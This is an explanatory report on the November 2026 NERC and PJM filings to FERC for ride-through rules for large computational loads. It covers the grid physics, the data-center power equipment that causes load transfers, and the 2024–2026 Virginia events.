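# The November 2026 NERC and PJM proposals on grid reliability rules for data centers and other large computational loads

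## The two proposals and the grid they concern

In November 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and PJM Interconnection each asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) to approve reliability rules for data centers and cryptocurrency mines. FERC regulates interstate electricity transmission in the United States. NERC writes mandatory technical standards for the high-voltage grid, and PJM runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. The proposals are separate (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026) and differ substantially in content, but the same problem prompted both. A short circuit on a distant power line can lead a data center to switch abruptly from grid power to its own batteries and generators. When many sites do so together, the grid can lose as much demand as a large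 city uses.

In the power industry, "load" means electricity demand, and a computational load is one that comes mainly from information technology equipment. A load transfer is a sudden switch from the grid to on-site power. The servers keep running, perhaps using as much electricity as before, but their demand on the grid disappears.

PJM filed its proposal on Monday, November 16, and asked that it take effect on January 16, 2027. The proposal would require existing and new computational loads of 50 megawatts (MW) or more to stay connected through brief voltage and frequency disturbances. PJM (2026) described the filing as a response to several load transfers in its region in recent years. The largest, on July 22, 2026, took nearly 3.9 gigawatts (GW, thousands of megawatts) of data center demand off the grid.

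The legal prompt predates the July event. On June 18 FERC (2026) issued a show-cause order in docket EL26-67-000, requiring PJM to defend its terms for large loads or propose better ones. Those terms are in PJM's tariff, the FERC-approved document under which it provides transmission service. FERC was "concerned that the Tariff does not specify ramp rate or ride-through requirements", as quoted by PJM (2026) in September. A ramp rate is the speed at which a site raises or lowers its consumption, and ride-through is the ability to stay connected during a disturbance. Egan and Choi (2026) presented a first draft to PJM's Planning Committee on September 8 in *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements*. "LCL" stands for Large Computational Load, the new category PJM wants in its tariff. The filing followed ten weeks later. It covers ride-through and leaves ramp rates for 2027.

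On the same day, PJM also proposed studying requests from large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). That plan covers how a site gets its connection and is separate from the ride-through proposal, which covers how the site behaves once connected.

NERC filed in the same month, ahead of the December 31 deadline set by FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), a July 16 order in docket RD26-7-000. In October 2025 the Secretary of Energy had directed FERC to consider reforms to the way large loads connect to the transmission system, and NERC supported prompt action in its comments on that initiative. In March 2026 NERC told FERC that it would speed up its own plan and submit a first set of standards by the end of the year. FERC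 made that date binding because it wanted "greater certainty than provided by voluntary timelines". It also asked for a workplan for a second set, due March 1, 2027.

In August, NERC (2026) opened a 30-day comment period on drafts of three new standards and two revised ones. In a companion notice, NERC (2026) sought comment on two new categories of company that the standards would apply to, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator. Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported on October 15 that the standards had passed their final ballot and still needed approval from NERC's board and federal regulators. The November petition came about eight months after the March 18 committee vote that authorized the project.

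### Who runs what

Section 215 of the Federal Power Act has FERC certify an outside organization to develop Reliability Standards, which become mandatory in the United States once FERC approves them. FERC certified NERC for this role in 2006. NERC drafts standards with the industry, puts them to a vote, and enforces the approved ones under FERC's oversight. FERC does not write the standards or operate any part of the grid, but it can order NERC to submit a standard on a particular matter, as it did in July, and can set a deadline. The standards protect what the statute calls the Bulk-Power System: the high-voltage network, its control systems and the generation needed to keep it reliable.

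Reliability Standards bind only the kinds of company that NERC registers, such as generator owners and transmission operators. NERC has had no category for companies whose only connection to the grid is using a lot of power, so it had to propose new categories alongside the standards.

PJM is a regional transmission organization. It owns no power lines, but it decides from minute to minute which power plants run and how hard, watches the flows on the lines, and tells plant and line operators what to do. Its planners study whether the network can take a new power plant or a new customer. PJM sets the terms of this service in its tariff, and the November 16 filing proposes a change to that tariff, which needs FERC's approval.

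The lines, substations and circuit breakers belong to transmission owners. A transmission owner builds the physical connection to a data center, sets the protective equipment on its own lines, and may impose technical conditions on customers that connect. Dominion matters most here because its territory includes the northern Virginia data center cluster. Dominion and another PJM transmission owner, American Electric Power (AEP), already have ride-through conditions, which Egan and Choi listed among the precedents for PJM's draft. A developer in Virginia must therefore already meet Dominion's conditions. If FERC approves both proposals, the same developer would also face PJM's and NERC's requirements, though how far federal authority extends over such customers is contested.

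### Frequency, voltage and faults

An electric grid's wires store almost no energy, so power plants must at every moment supply as much power as customers use and the grid loses. A surplus first speeds up the large spinning generators, and a shortfall first slows them down. These generators turn in step across an entire synchronous grid. PJM belongs to the Eastern Interconnection, the synchronous grid of eastern North America, whose generators together keep the alternating current close to 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz (Hz).

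When demand exceeds supply the generators slow down and the frequency falls. When demand vanishes, turbines go on pushing as hard as before against a smaller resistance, and the frequency rises. How fast it rises follows from the energy in the spinning machines. That energy grows with the square of their speed, so the initial rate is

rate of frequency change = 60 Hz × (surplus power) ÷ (2 × stored energy).

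Suppose the rotating machines hold 2,000 gigawatt-seconds of energy, roughly the right figure for the Eastern Interconnection, and 4 GW of demand disappears at once. The frequency starts to rise at 60 × 4 ÷ (2 × 2,000), or 0.06 Hz per second. Operators normally keep frequency within a few hundredths of a hertz of its target, so at that rate it could leave its normal range in about a second. Automatic controls then begin to reduce the generators' output, which stops the rise. Losing the same 4 GW of demand would raise frequency much faster on a small grid, because fewer machines would share the surplus.

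Unlike frequency, which is nearly the same from Florida to Ontario, voltage varies locally with the current in nearby lines and the equipment that supports it. Heavy current through a line lowers the voltage along it, so operators switch in devices such as capacitor banks to raise the voltage again. If the customers at the far end suddenly stop drawing current, most of the voltage drop disappears while the capacitors are still on, and local voltage jumps. Even if the Eastern Interconnection as a whole can tolerate a load transfer, the transfer can still cause voltage problems in part of Virginia. PJM described both effects after the July event, when its operators and Dominion's had to handle surplus generation and spikes in transmission voltage and frequency.

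Engineers state voltage in per unit (p.u.), a fraction of the normal value, so they can compare equipment with different ratings. On a 230-kilovolt line, 0.7 p.u. is 161 kilovolts. Voltage stays near 1 p.u. in ordinary operation. For example, AEP uses limits of 0.92 and 1.05 p.u. for its transmission system.

What takes voltage well outside such limits is usually a fault, a short circuit on a line or other equipment. Lightning can cause one, or a tree, or a failed insulator. Current rushes toward the short circuit, and voltage there falls nearly to zero. Farther away it falls less. In the simplest textbook model, the voltage that remains at a substation during the fault is

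V = Z₂ ÷ (Z₁ + Z₂),

where Z₁ is the impedance (the opposition to alternating current) between the substation and the power sources behind it, and Z₂ is the impedance between the substation and the fault. If the two are equal, voltage drops to 0.5 p.u. If the fault is nine times as far away in electrical terms as the sources, voltage drops only to 0.9. One fault thus spreads a dip of varying depth over a wide area, and every data center in that area experiences it at practically the same instant.

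The dip is brief because protective relays detect the fault and open circuit breakers on either side of it, which isolates the damaged section and lets voltage recover elsewhere. A fault that this equipment disconnects as designed is called a normally cleared fault, and the process usually takes about a tenth of a second, or six cycles of the current. If a breaker sticks, backup protection has to act and the dip lasts longer. Normally cleared faults are routine. Planners design the network to keep operating without the faulted line, and most customers notice at most a flicker of the lights.

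The weak point in that design is its assumption that customers will draw roughly as much power after a fault as before it. If they do, the network will settle. This requires ride-through, meaning that a site stays connected during the voltage or frequency disturbance and resumes normal consumption afterward. The idea comes from the supply side, where a wind or solar farm that disconnects during a fault causes the opposite problem, a sudden shortage. NERC's standard PRC-029-1 covers ride-through by such plants, and Egan and Choi plotted its voltage curve beside those that various bodies have drawn up for data centers.

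### How the two proposals divide the work

NERC's first set of standards is national and mostly concerns process and information. In an August briefing for a working group at ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, NERC (2026) said the first phase would take the actions likely to make the most difference among those it could finish in 2026. This phase would borrow from existing standards for connecting power plants and lines, and would leave out technical specifics that are still evolving or may vary by region. The resulting duties are to study a large site before it connects, exchange data, keep lines of communication open, coordinate protective equipment, and record what happens in a disturbance.

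NERC set aside technical specifics such as a common numerical limit for ride-through. Under its first phase, a grid operator should learn much more about how a data center will respond to a voltage dip to 0.6 p.u., and should have recordings afterward to check the prediction. This information helps planners, who cannot guard against behavior they do not know about, but it does not keep a data center connected during a dip.

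PJM's proposal would set numerical limits for its own region. It would specify how low voltage may fall, and for how long, before a site may disconnect; how far frequency may deviate; and how quickly the site must return to its earlier consumption. By September, Texas regulators had given final approval to ERCOT's ride-through rule, and MISO, which runs much of the Midwestern grid, had drafted one. A company that builds in several regions therefore faces several sets of limits, at least for now. A NERC working group has drafted a request for a national standard on disturbance performance, with a voltage curve, but the request is not part of the November petition.

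There is a case for this order of work, because equipment and networks differ and NERC would have had difficulty settling one national curve in eight months. The drawback is that the national part of the program does the least to stop load transfers directly. PJM asked for its rules to take effect two months after filing, with a transition period for existing sites, while NERC's standards will each follow an implementation plan after FERC approves them. The drafts came with three such plans. The two efforts could still converge, because PJM says it will refine its requirements in light of operating experience, technical studies, and whatever NERC or FERC later adopts.

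### How much load is at stake

PJM estimates that it already serves about 10 GW of large computational load and forecasts up to 30 GW more by 2030. For comparison, a large nuclear reactor produces about 1 GW. The 3.9 GW of load that disconnected from the grid in July equals nearly two-fifths of the current total, although some of it may have come from sites below the 50 MW threshold.

The two figures total 40 GW by 2030, which is better read as an upper bound because PJM's wording is "up to". The starting point for the growth is also uncertain. POWER Magazine, drawing on a PJM filing of August 13, gives a forecast rise in peak demand of about 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with data centers accounting for roughly 30 GW. If that is the same 30 GW, part of it is already included in today's 10 GW. Even so, computational load in the region would roughly triple or more within four years if developers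 build what PJM expects. PJM's board has warned of about 70 GW of new large-load demand by 2038.

Most public argument about these forecasts is about a shortage of generation. About 15 GW of generation has retired in PJM's territory since 2022, and PJM's last two capacity auctions, in which it buys commitments from power plants years ahead, fell short of the reliability requirement. Ride-through rules address a different problem, the surplus of power that appears within seconds when customers disconnect at the same time, which building more power plants would not prevent. The size of the surplus depends on how many sites experience the same voltage dip and how their equipment reacts, so growth clustered in one area, as in northern Virginia, adds more risk than the same number of gigawatts spread across 13 states.

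## Why data centers leave the grid during a fault

A data center leaves the grid during a fault when its own equipment detects the voltage dip and switches to on-site power, often before the utility's circuit breakers have cleared the fault. The IEEE 1159 standard, as Schneider Electric's *Power Quality Challenges Data Centers Face Today* (2025) summarizes it, defines a voltage dip, or sag, as a fall to between 0.1 and 0.9 p.u. that lasts from half a cycle to one minute. A normally cleared fault lasts about a tenth of a second, near the short end of that range. Whether the site switches to on-site power depends on which devices can react in that time, and at what voltage.

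### From the substation to the server

Power reaches a large site at more than 100 kilovolts. In the general layout that NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026) describes, the main transformer lowers the voltage to between 13.8 and 34.5 kilovolts, and smaller transformers lower it again to a few hundred volts. Transformers pass a voltage dip through, though their winding connections can change its depth. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026), a review of 160 documents, points out that the dip can therefore be deeper at equipment inside a site than at the grid connection, where instruments measure it.

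The next component is the switchgear, the breakers and switches that route power around the site. Its relays can open a breaker when voltage or frequency moves too far or too fast, and each owner chooses the levels and delays. NERC expects most of these relays not to affect how a site responds to a grid disturbance, although they may have done so in some past events. An automatic transfer switch moves the site between the utility and its generators. Its mechanical contacts take 10 to 30 cycles (0.17 to 0.5 seconds) to switch, and a normally cleared fault is over by then.

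The uninterruptible power supply (UPS) usually determines whether a data center leaves the grid during a fault. A UPS is battery-backed equipment that keeps servers running when grid power sags or fails. In the common double-conversion type, a rectifier turns alternating current into direct current, and an inverter turns it back into clean alternating current for the servers. A battery is connected to the direct-current link between the two. If the rectifier stops, the battery feeds the inverter and the servers run without interruption.

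Servers need the same power whatever the grid voltage, so the rectifier draws more current as voltage falls:

I ÷ I₀ = 1 ÷ V,

where V is the voltage in p.u. and I₀ the normal current. At 0.7 p.u. the current is 43% above normal, and at 0.5 p.u. it doubles. When the current reaches the rectifier's limit, the rectifier shuts down and the battery takes over, as Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Loads*, a report for the Energy Systems Integration Group, a nonprofit organization of grid engineers. Suppose the limit is 125% of full-load current. A fully loaded unit can then run from the grid down to 0.8 p.u. (1 ÷ 1.25). A unit at half load, which is common where owners install duplicates, has enough current to go down to 0.4 p.u. Some of the sensitivity therefore comes from settings, which are easier to change than hardware.

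*PERC1 Data Center Modeling* (Kosterev, 2026) gives typical settings for PERC1, a model that grid planners use to simulate an uninterruptible power supply (UPS). A NERC working group had asked manufacturers and data center operators for the values. The modeled UPS stops drawing grid power within one cycle when voltage falls to about 0.7 p.u. (70% of nominal). After voltage recovers to about 0.9 p.u., the UPS waits roughly 4 to 10 seconds, then takes another 10 to 15 seconds to ramp its grid demand back up. A voltage dip lasting a tenth of a second can therefore cut the site's demand, wholly or partly, for 14 to 25 seconds.

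*Hosting Capacity Assessment of Data Centers with Voltage Ride-Through Capability* (2026) models a site that tolerates voltage dips much better, switching entirely to battery only after voltage has been below 0.50 p.u. for more than 250 milliseconds. Such a site would keep drawing some grid power through nearly every normally cleared fault. Real sites may match neither description. Cheerla and Yogarathnam found no published study that fits PERC1 to a measured data center event.

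A UPS's response to a fault also depends on its operating mode. According to NERC, a significant share of data centers run their UPS units in eco-mode, in which power skips both conversions and flows to the servers through an electronic switch. This saves energy but narrows the voltage range the unit tolerates. In NERC's example, the unit leaves eco-mode when voltage falls outside 0.95 to 1.05 p.u., and it can do so in under 2 milliseconds. A dip to 0.91 p.u. would usually return it to double conversion, with the site's draw from the grid staying about the same, while a dip to 0.7 p.u. could switch it to battery. A UPS can also fail over to an emergency bypass. Dharmawardena (2025) notes that this causes little change at the grid connection, but the site will respond differently to the next fault because the servers' own power supplies are then connected directly to the grid.

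Those power supplies make the last conversions before the chips. Each contains a capacitor that carries the load across very short gaps. If no power arrives during the dip, it lasts for

t = C × (V₁² − V₂²) ÷ (2 × P),

where C is the capacitance, V₁ the normal voltage across the capacitor, V₂ the lowest voltage at which the supply still works, and P the power it delivers. Plausible values for a 3-kilowatt unit are 2,000 microfarads and a fall from 400 to 300 volts, which give 23 milliseconds, or less than a cycle and a half. In tests that Cheerla and Yogarathnam cite, computer equipment mostly drops out somewhere between 0.5 and 0.7 p.u., depending on how long the dip lasts.

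Some designs replace the large central UPS with small battery units in the server racks that can power the load for tens of seconds. One site of roughly 200 MW with this design stayed on the grid through a voltage dip to 0.50 p.u. while its current doubled. A deep dip therefore does not always cause a load transfer.

Cooling equipment responds to a fault separately from the electronics. Fans, pumps and chillers account for about 10 to 25% of a data center's load, and electronics for 60 to 85%, according to Zamani and Ghorashi (2026), in *Consideration for EMT Modeling of Data Center Loads*. Many of the motors run through variable-speed drives, whose settings determine when they stop. Cooling usually has separate wiring, and some of it has no backup supply. *Can STATCOM and UPS-Based Voltage Support Mitigate Fault-Induced Reductions* (2026) therefore measures separately whether the UPS rectifier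 stops and whether the auxiliary equipment keeps running. *EMT Modeling and Coordinated Mode-Transition Ride-Through Control of Modern Data Centers* (2026) simulates a 100 MW site where recovery also differs: the UPS ramps back gradually after the dip, while the cooling motors draw a burst of power as they reconnect, then settle at their earlier level.

Backup generators, the slowest stage, need more than five seconds to start, and the battery carries the load until then. Common battery runtimes range from one or two minutes at the largest sites to 10 or 15 minutes at those serving financial firms, according to Meier and colleagues. Once a generator starts, it usually has to run for 20 to 30 minutes, because short runs at low load wear out the engine. A site that could have returned to the grid from battery in seconds will then stay off it for at least that long.

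A diesel rotary UPS stores energy in a flywheel instead of a battery, and it starts its engine and transfers the load to it as soon as it detects a voltage dip. Staff typically have to switch the site back to the grid by hand, according to NERC's *Incident Review* of a July 2024 load transfer, so a brief dip can keep the load off the grid for a long time.

### The tolerance curve behind the settings

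Many of these thresholds derive from the Information Technology Industry Council (ITIC) curve, which sets out how long computer equipment should keep working at a given voltage. It was formerly called the CBEMA curve, after the trade association's earlier name.

| Voltage at the equipment | Equipment should keep working for |
|---|---|
| 0 p.u. (complete loss) | 20 milliseconds |
| 0.7 p.u. | 0.5 seconds |
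| 0.8 p.u. | 10 seconds |
| 0.9 to 1.1 p.u. | Indefinitely |
| 1.2 p.u. | 0.5 seconds |

Just below 0.7 p.u., the required tolerance drops from half a second to 20 milliseconds. A normally cleared fault lasts longer than 20 milliseconds but well under half a second, so the curve requires equipment to ride through an ordinary fault only if the voltage at the equipment stays at or above 0.7 p.u. In the simple model of the previous section, voltage falls below that level wherever the impedance to the fault is less than about 2.3 times the impedance to the power sources (0.7 ÷ 0.3). Planning guidance uses the same threshold. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that if a site's settings are unknown, planners should assume that 20 milliseconds below 0.7 p.u. will take it off the grid for the rest of the simulation.

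UPS settings follow the curve most closely in eco-mode, because the servers run directly on grid power and the UPS has to take over within their 20-millisecond limit. *Reducing Data-Center Load Transfers with Ride-Through-Aware Voltage Control* (2026) explains that servers may reset or shut down if a sag lasts longer than the equipment can tolerate. The case for such tight settings is weaker in double conversion, because the inverter already shields the servers from the grid. But the owner still has little to gain from making the rectifier work through a deep dip when the battery can carry the load.

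Meier and colleagues argue that the curve is meant to keep equipment reliable, not to keep large sites connected to the grid. They say its voltages and durations do not match those of real grid faults, and that large loads need a separate curve based on what the grid requires. They add that owners and vendors often keep equipment specifications confidential, so a grid operator may not know at what voltage a site will disconnect.

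### Counters and reclosing lines

When a data center has a battery UPS, a single voltage dip usually removes its demand from the grid for only seconds, but repeated dips can remove it for hours. NERC interviewed data center owners after the 2024 event and found that some sites count voltage dips and move to backup power after a set number within a set time, typically three within one minute. The site then stays off the grid until staff reconnect it by hand. Owners use this rule because repeated dips suggest a failing supply and each switch to battery uses some of its charge.

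Utilities can cause repeated voltage dips when they try to put a faulted line back in service. Most faults on overhead lines are temporary, so after relays open the breakers, automatic controls close them again to check whether the fault has cleared. If it hasn't, voltage dips again until the relays reopen the breakers.

A permanent fault on a line with three reclosing attempts at each end can expose nearby customers to six voltage dips in 82 seconds, none longer than 66 milliseconds. In this example, with times rounded from NERC's account, the fault causes the first dip at 0 seconds, and both ends reclose together at 0.5 seconds, causing the second. One end tries again at 16 seconds and the other at 21, and their last attempts come at 76 and 82 seconds. Each of these four attempts causes another dip.

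A site with Kosterev's typical settings and no counter switches to battery power at the first dip. The second dip restarts its waiting period, so the site begins returning to the grid 5 to 11 seconds into the sequence and would draw full power again at 15 to 26 seconds. The dips at 16 and 21 seconds send it back to battery. It recovers by about 46 seconds, switches to battery again at 76 seconds, and is back on the grid for good in under two minutes.

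A site with a counter set to three dips in a minute does the same until the third dip, at the 16-second mark. It then stays on backup power, even though voltage returns to normal a fraction of a second later.

If the utility spaced each round of attempts more than a minute apart, the count would never reach three. If the counter ignored dips shorter than six cycles, as some sites' counters now do, it would count none of the six. Cheerla and Yogarathnam mention an Ohio site that went through four dips below 0.9 p.u. without reducing its load, because its logic counted them differently from its neighbors'. They also note that reclosing can disconnect a site even without a counter, because the pause before the breakers close again can keep voltage below the UPS threshold for too long.

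### Why sites leave together

Data centers can leave the grid at the same moment without signaling one another because the dip reaches them all at once, and those with similar thresholds respond within the same few cycles. Sites with counters record the same dips from the same line, so they reach a count of three together. In *Data Center Event*, Bauer (2025) counted about 60 separate load points in the 2024 event at 25 to 30 substations, each of which lost between 2 and 85 MW.

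Similar settings do not make the response fully predictable. One site in Dominion's territory dropped about a fifth of its load when voltage on the worst-affected phase fell to 0.72 p.u. for 67 milliseconds. Seven weeks later it dropped all of its load when voltage fell to 0.75 p.u. for 75 milliseconds. Cheerla and Yogarathnam suggest that the slightly longer dip, a change of settings, or the way voltage was measured could explain the difference. Faults on only one or two phases add to the uncertainty, because a site may shed load mainly on those phases and keep running with an unbalanced load.

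The first sites to leave can also cause others to leave. Their departure raises local voltage, and equipment elsewhere may transfer in response, as happened in July 2026. A simulation in *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (2026) reproduces the voltage rise, with grid voltage settling above its starting value after a data center trips and the fault clears. A planner who checks sites one at a time, and only for low voltage, would miss this chain of events.

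### Load transfer and its neighbors

According to Texas RE's *Large Load Risk*, a NERC working group's draft white paper introduced the term "customer-initiated load reduction" for these events. The name reflects who disconnects the load. NERC found that in the 2024 event, the customers' own protection and controls, rather than the utility's equipment, disconnected all of the missing demand. The term also covers sites that cut their consumption without switching to another source.

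In a trip, protection disconnects the equipment, nothing replaces the grid supply, and the computers stop. Cryptocurrency mines generally have neither a UPS nor backup generators, according to Meier and colleagues, so their machines shut down when the voltage dips deeply. Some AI training sites also omit the UPS for their computing equipment. They save the state of a training run at intervals, so a power failure erases only the work done since the last save. For the first few seconds, a trip and a load transfer have the same effect on the grid. Afterward, the transferred site still has its full computing load running and can return it to the grid as soon as its controls or staff allow, which may itself be a problem if many sites return at once.

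In an ordered curtailment, a grid operator tells a site to reduce its demand, usually because supply is short or a line is overloaded. The operator chooses the amount and timing, so it can plan for the change. According to Meier's *NERC Computational Load Update* (2026), NERC's August drafts would require data center owners to follow these instructions. In demand response, a customer reduces its demand in return for payment or to avoid high prices, as cryptocurrency miners often do. Demand response can be hard to forecast, but faults don't trigger it, and it normally relieves the grid when power is scarce. A load transfer, by contrast, happens without notice and leaves the grid with surplus power.

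The fast power swings of AI training have a different cause. Thousands of processors work in step, so a site's demand can rise and fall rhythmically while the grid is healthy and the site stays connected. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Dominion recorded one such cycle at about 0.4 hertz, or once every two and a half seconds, and at first mistook it for a stability problem. NERC distinguishes swings in normal operation from those that follow a grid disturbance, and treats both as risks. A drop in computing work and a switch to backup power may look the same at the grid connection, but recordings from inside the site can show which one occurred.

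### A success for one side only

Data center owners judge their power systems by uptime, with typical targets from 99% to 99.999%. The strictest target allows about five minutes of downtime a year. According to NERC, most current designs aim only to keep the computers running and don't account for the grid's resilience. A load transfer serves that aim because the batteries take over when the voltage dips, and customers keep their service. But it also immediately leaves the grid operator with an unplanned surplus of power and rising voltage.

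Cautious settings also make sense for each owner individually, because an unnecessary transfer to backup power causes some battery wear and burns perhaps half an hour of diesel, while a missed one could crash thousands of servers. An owner who voluntarily loosened the settings would take on any extra risk, but most of the benefit would go to everyone else on the network.

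## Load transfers on record and their effect on the grid

PJM has reported three large load transfers, all in Dominion's territory in Virginia, on July 10, 2024; February 17, 2025; and July 22, 2026. Texas has had many more sudden losses of demand, mostly at cryptocurrency mines.

### Virginia in 2024 and 2025

At about 7 p.m. on July 10, 2024, a lightning arrester, which protects a power line from voltage surges, failed on a 230-kilovolt line and caused a permanent short circuit. Automatic reclosing then produced the six voltage dips in 82 seconds described in the previous section. During the dips, voltage in the area that lost load fell to 0.25–0.40 p.u.

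About 1,500 MW of demand left the grid, all of it from data centers. NERC found that about 1,260 MW of this dropped off together at the third dip and did not return for hours. It attributed most of the loss to the sites' dip counters, a design that *Large Load Disturbance & Industry Efforts* (Bauer, 2025) calls "3 strikes you're out". Frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz and returned to 60.0 Hz in about four minutes. Voltage reached 1.07 p.u., or about 246 kilovolts on a 230-kilovolt line, and operators switched off capacitor banks to lower it.

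NERC judged that neither frequency nor voltage had risen far enough to endanger the grid. It was concerned because planners had long prepared for the sudden loss of a large power plant, but not for a sudden loss of demand on this scale.

In September 2026 David Souder, who directs PJM's system operations, called that summer's event "the third separate measurable event in the last two years", according to PJM. The second was on February 17, 2025. PJM puts it at about 1,500 MW, while *Practical Guidance and Considerations for Large Load Interconnections* (Thomas, Quint and Baker, 2025) gives 1,800 MW for the second northern Virginia event. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog and a weak source, attributes it to a fault on a high-voltage line and says about 40 data centers were involved.

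Souder presumably used "measurable" to mean large. A May 2025 tally by Eric Meier of ERCOT also lists two faults in AEP's territory that tripped data centers of 68 and 80 MW. Part of AEP's network is in PJM. Meier presented the tally in a webinar for CIGRE USNC (2025), the US branch of an international association of grid engineers.

### July 22, 2026: six dips and two waves

The largest event began at 7:56 a.m., when a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on 230-kilovolt line 2031, just outside Dominion's Roundtable substation. Dominion's preliminary explanation is that improperly tightened bolts had made the connection overheat. The resulting short circuit between two phases drew 28,800 amperes. Relays cleared the fault in two to three cycles (33 to 50 milliseconds), and did the same each time the line reclosed onto it.

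Wharton (2026) presented PJM's account of the morning, *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, to PJM's Operating Committee alongside Dominion's account. The sequence below uses Dominion's times.

| Seconds after the first fault | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The line trips, recloses at once and trips again |
| 16 | One end recloses and trips |
| 21 | The other end recloses and trips |
| 24 | 2,970 MW of load leaves |
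| 76 and 81 | Each end makes its last attempt and locks out |
| 91 | A further 1,099 MW leaves; a capacitor bank switches off |
| 105 and 125 | Two more capacitor banks switch off |
| 176 and 226 | Two reactors, which lower voltage, switch on |

The dips came at almost exactly the same intervals as in 2024. Dominion recorded the first wave just after the third and fourth dips, when a counter set to three dips in a minute would have acted. PJM's readings of its exports to neighboring grids support that timing, because they jump between 7:56:15 and 7:56:45, the half-minute that includes the third and fourth dips. Neither company has attributed the July event to counters. PJM said only that the cause was probably how the sites ride through voltage disturbances.

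The second wave is harder to explain. According to PJM, voltage rose when the first sites left the grid, and the high voltage caused more sites to switch to backup power. But Dominion's log places the second wave ten seconds after the last dip, so the final two dips may have contributed. The recorded times can't establish the cause because PJM's load readings show the whole drop complete by 7:56:45, nearly a minute before Dominion's time for the second wave. Control-room systems collect measurements at intervals, and the two companies' times may not match to the second.

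PJM's surplus first flowed to its neighbors, raising its net exports from 2,119 to 5,304 MW in 30 seconds, so power plants across the Eastern Interconnection helped absorb it. Over about a minute, PJM's area control error, which measures how far a grid operator's supply is out of balance with its demand and scheduled exchanges, went from a shortage of 246 MW to a surplus of 3,928 MW. Operators ordered power plants to reduce output and brought the error back within its limit in nine minutes, within the 30 minutes allowed by NERC's standard.

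The data centers returned to the grid within half an hour, much sooner than in 2024. But Texas RE, which oversees reliability standards in Texas, noted that conditions took longer than usual to return to normal. Reuters reporter Tim McLaughlin wrote that day that the voltage disturbance could be felt from Washington to Chicago.

### Why the published totals differ

Published figures for the July event range from 3 GW to just over 4 GW, mainly because they measure different things. Demand across PJM fell by 3,779 MW (from 99,984 to 96,205 MW), which PJM rounds to 3,800 MW. Demand in Dominion's zone alone fell by 3,869 MW (from 17,448 to 13,579 MW), which matches the "nearly 3.9 GW" in PJM's November announcement. Dominion's two waves add up to 4,069 MW. PJM's "nearly 4,000 MW" could be a looser rounding of any of these figures, or of the peak in its area control error. Texas RE's figure of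 roughly 3,000 MW is close to the size of the first wave alone.

The zone's load fell by more than PJM's, probably because demand elsewhere was still rising at eight on a July morning and offset part of the loss in the regional total. An increase of 90 MW, less than a tenth of a percent of PJM's load, would account for the difference. The two waves add up to more than the zone's net drop, possibly because some sites from the first wave had returned before the second, or because other customers drew more power as voltage rose. About 3.9 GW is the best single figure for the load missing at the low point, since it comes from the zone where the data centers are.

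The load that transferred off the grid was 22% of the demand in Dominion's zone. The two clusters involved, in Loudoun and Prince William counties, have maximum loads of about 4,250 and 2,190 MW. The transferred load was three-fifths of their combined maximum, but a larger share of what they were drawing that morning, since they were probably running below maximum.

### Scaling up the frequency rise

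If frequency rises in proportion to the load lost, the 2024 event gives a forecast for 2026:

0.047 Hz × (3,869 ÷ 1,500) = 0.121 Hz.

The forecast peak was 60.121 Hz, but PJM measured 60.092 Hz, a rise about a quarter smaller than forecast. It therefore took about 4,200 MW to raise frequency by 0.1 Hz in 2026, compared with about 3,200 MW in 2024.

Part of the gap probably comes from the generators' governors, the automatic controls that cut a turbine's output when frequency rises. Governors commonly ignore deviations smaller than about 0.036 Hz to avoid reacting to every small fluctuation. The 2024 event barely passed that level, so they responded little. The 2026 event went well past it, so many more machines would have helped stop the rise.

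The frequency peak also depends on how much load leaves the grid at once. Comparing only the largest simultaneous losses, 1,260 MW in 2024 and 2,970 MW in 2026, gives a forecast rise of 0.111 Hz, which closes about a third of the gap. This adjustment relies on Dominion's times for the two waves, and PJM's readings cast some doubt on them.

Measurement error could easily explain the rest of the difference. The calculation assumes that frequency started at exactly 60 Hz on both days. If it started at 60.01 Hz in 2024, the true rise that evening was 0.037 Hz and the forecast for 2026 falls to 0.095 Hz, almost exactly what PJM measured. PJM's instruments may also have missed the top of a short peak. However, a grid usually has more power plants running at 7 p.m. in July than at 8 a.m., which should have made the 2026 rise larger for each megawatt lost.

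Either way, frequency stayed far from the levels that endanger power plants. In the Eastern Interconnection, NERC's standard PRC-024 prohibits protective relays from disconnecting generators for high frequency while it is below 60.5 Hz. At the ratios of lost load to frequency rise seen in 2024 and 2026, reaching 60.5 Hz would take a sudden loss of about 16 to 21 GW of load. That is a long extrapolation from two events, but it suggests that high frequency will not be the first problem in the East.

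### High voltage near the data centers

The size of the Eastern Interconnection does much less to protect local voltage. The July loss was under 4% of PJM's demand, but nearly all of it came from two neighboring counties, and only nearby equipment could correct the voltage.

The mechanism involves reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that flows back and forth without doing useful work. Too little of it in an area lowers voltage and too much raises it. Lines consume reactive power in proportion to the square of the current they carry, so when the current in a line halves, its consumption falls to a quarter. Capacitor banks supply reactive power in proportion to the square of the voltage:

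Q ÷ Q₀ = V²,

where Q₀ is the bank's output at normal voltage and V is the voltage in p.u. At 1.07 p.u., the peak in 2024, a bank supplies 14% more than normal. When a large block of load leaves, the lines therefore need much less reactive power just as the capacitors begin to supply more of it.

In July 2026 some capacitor banks tripped on their own overvoltage protection, and operators dealt with the rest. The last step in Dominion's timeline was switching on a reactor, nearly four minutes after the first fault. Until then, much of the voltage control came from generators, whose voltage regulators make them absorb reactive power when voltage is high. In Dominion's examples, generators close to the data centers absorbed 266 megavars (millions of volt-amperes of reactive power), and generators farther away absorbed 150 megavars.

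A generator can absorb only a limited amount of reactive power. Doing so weakens its magnetic field, and if the field becomes too weak, the generator can fall out of step with the grid, so protection equipment may disconnect it first. Losing the generator would help lower the frequency by removing surplus power, but it would make the voltage problem worse because the generator was holding voltage down. Neither PJM nor Dominion reported that this happened in July.

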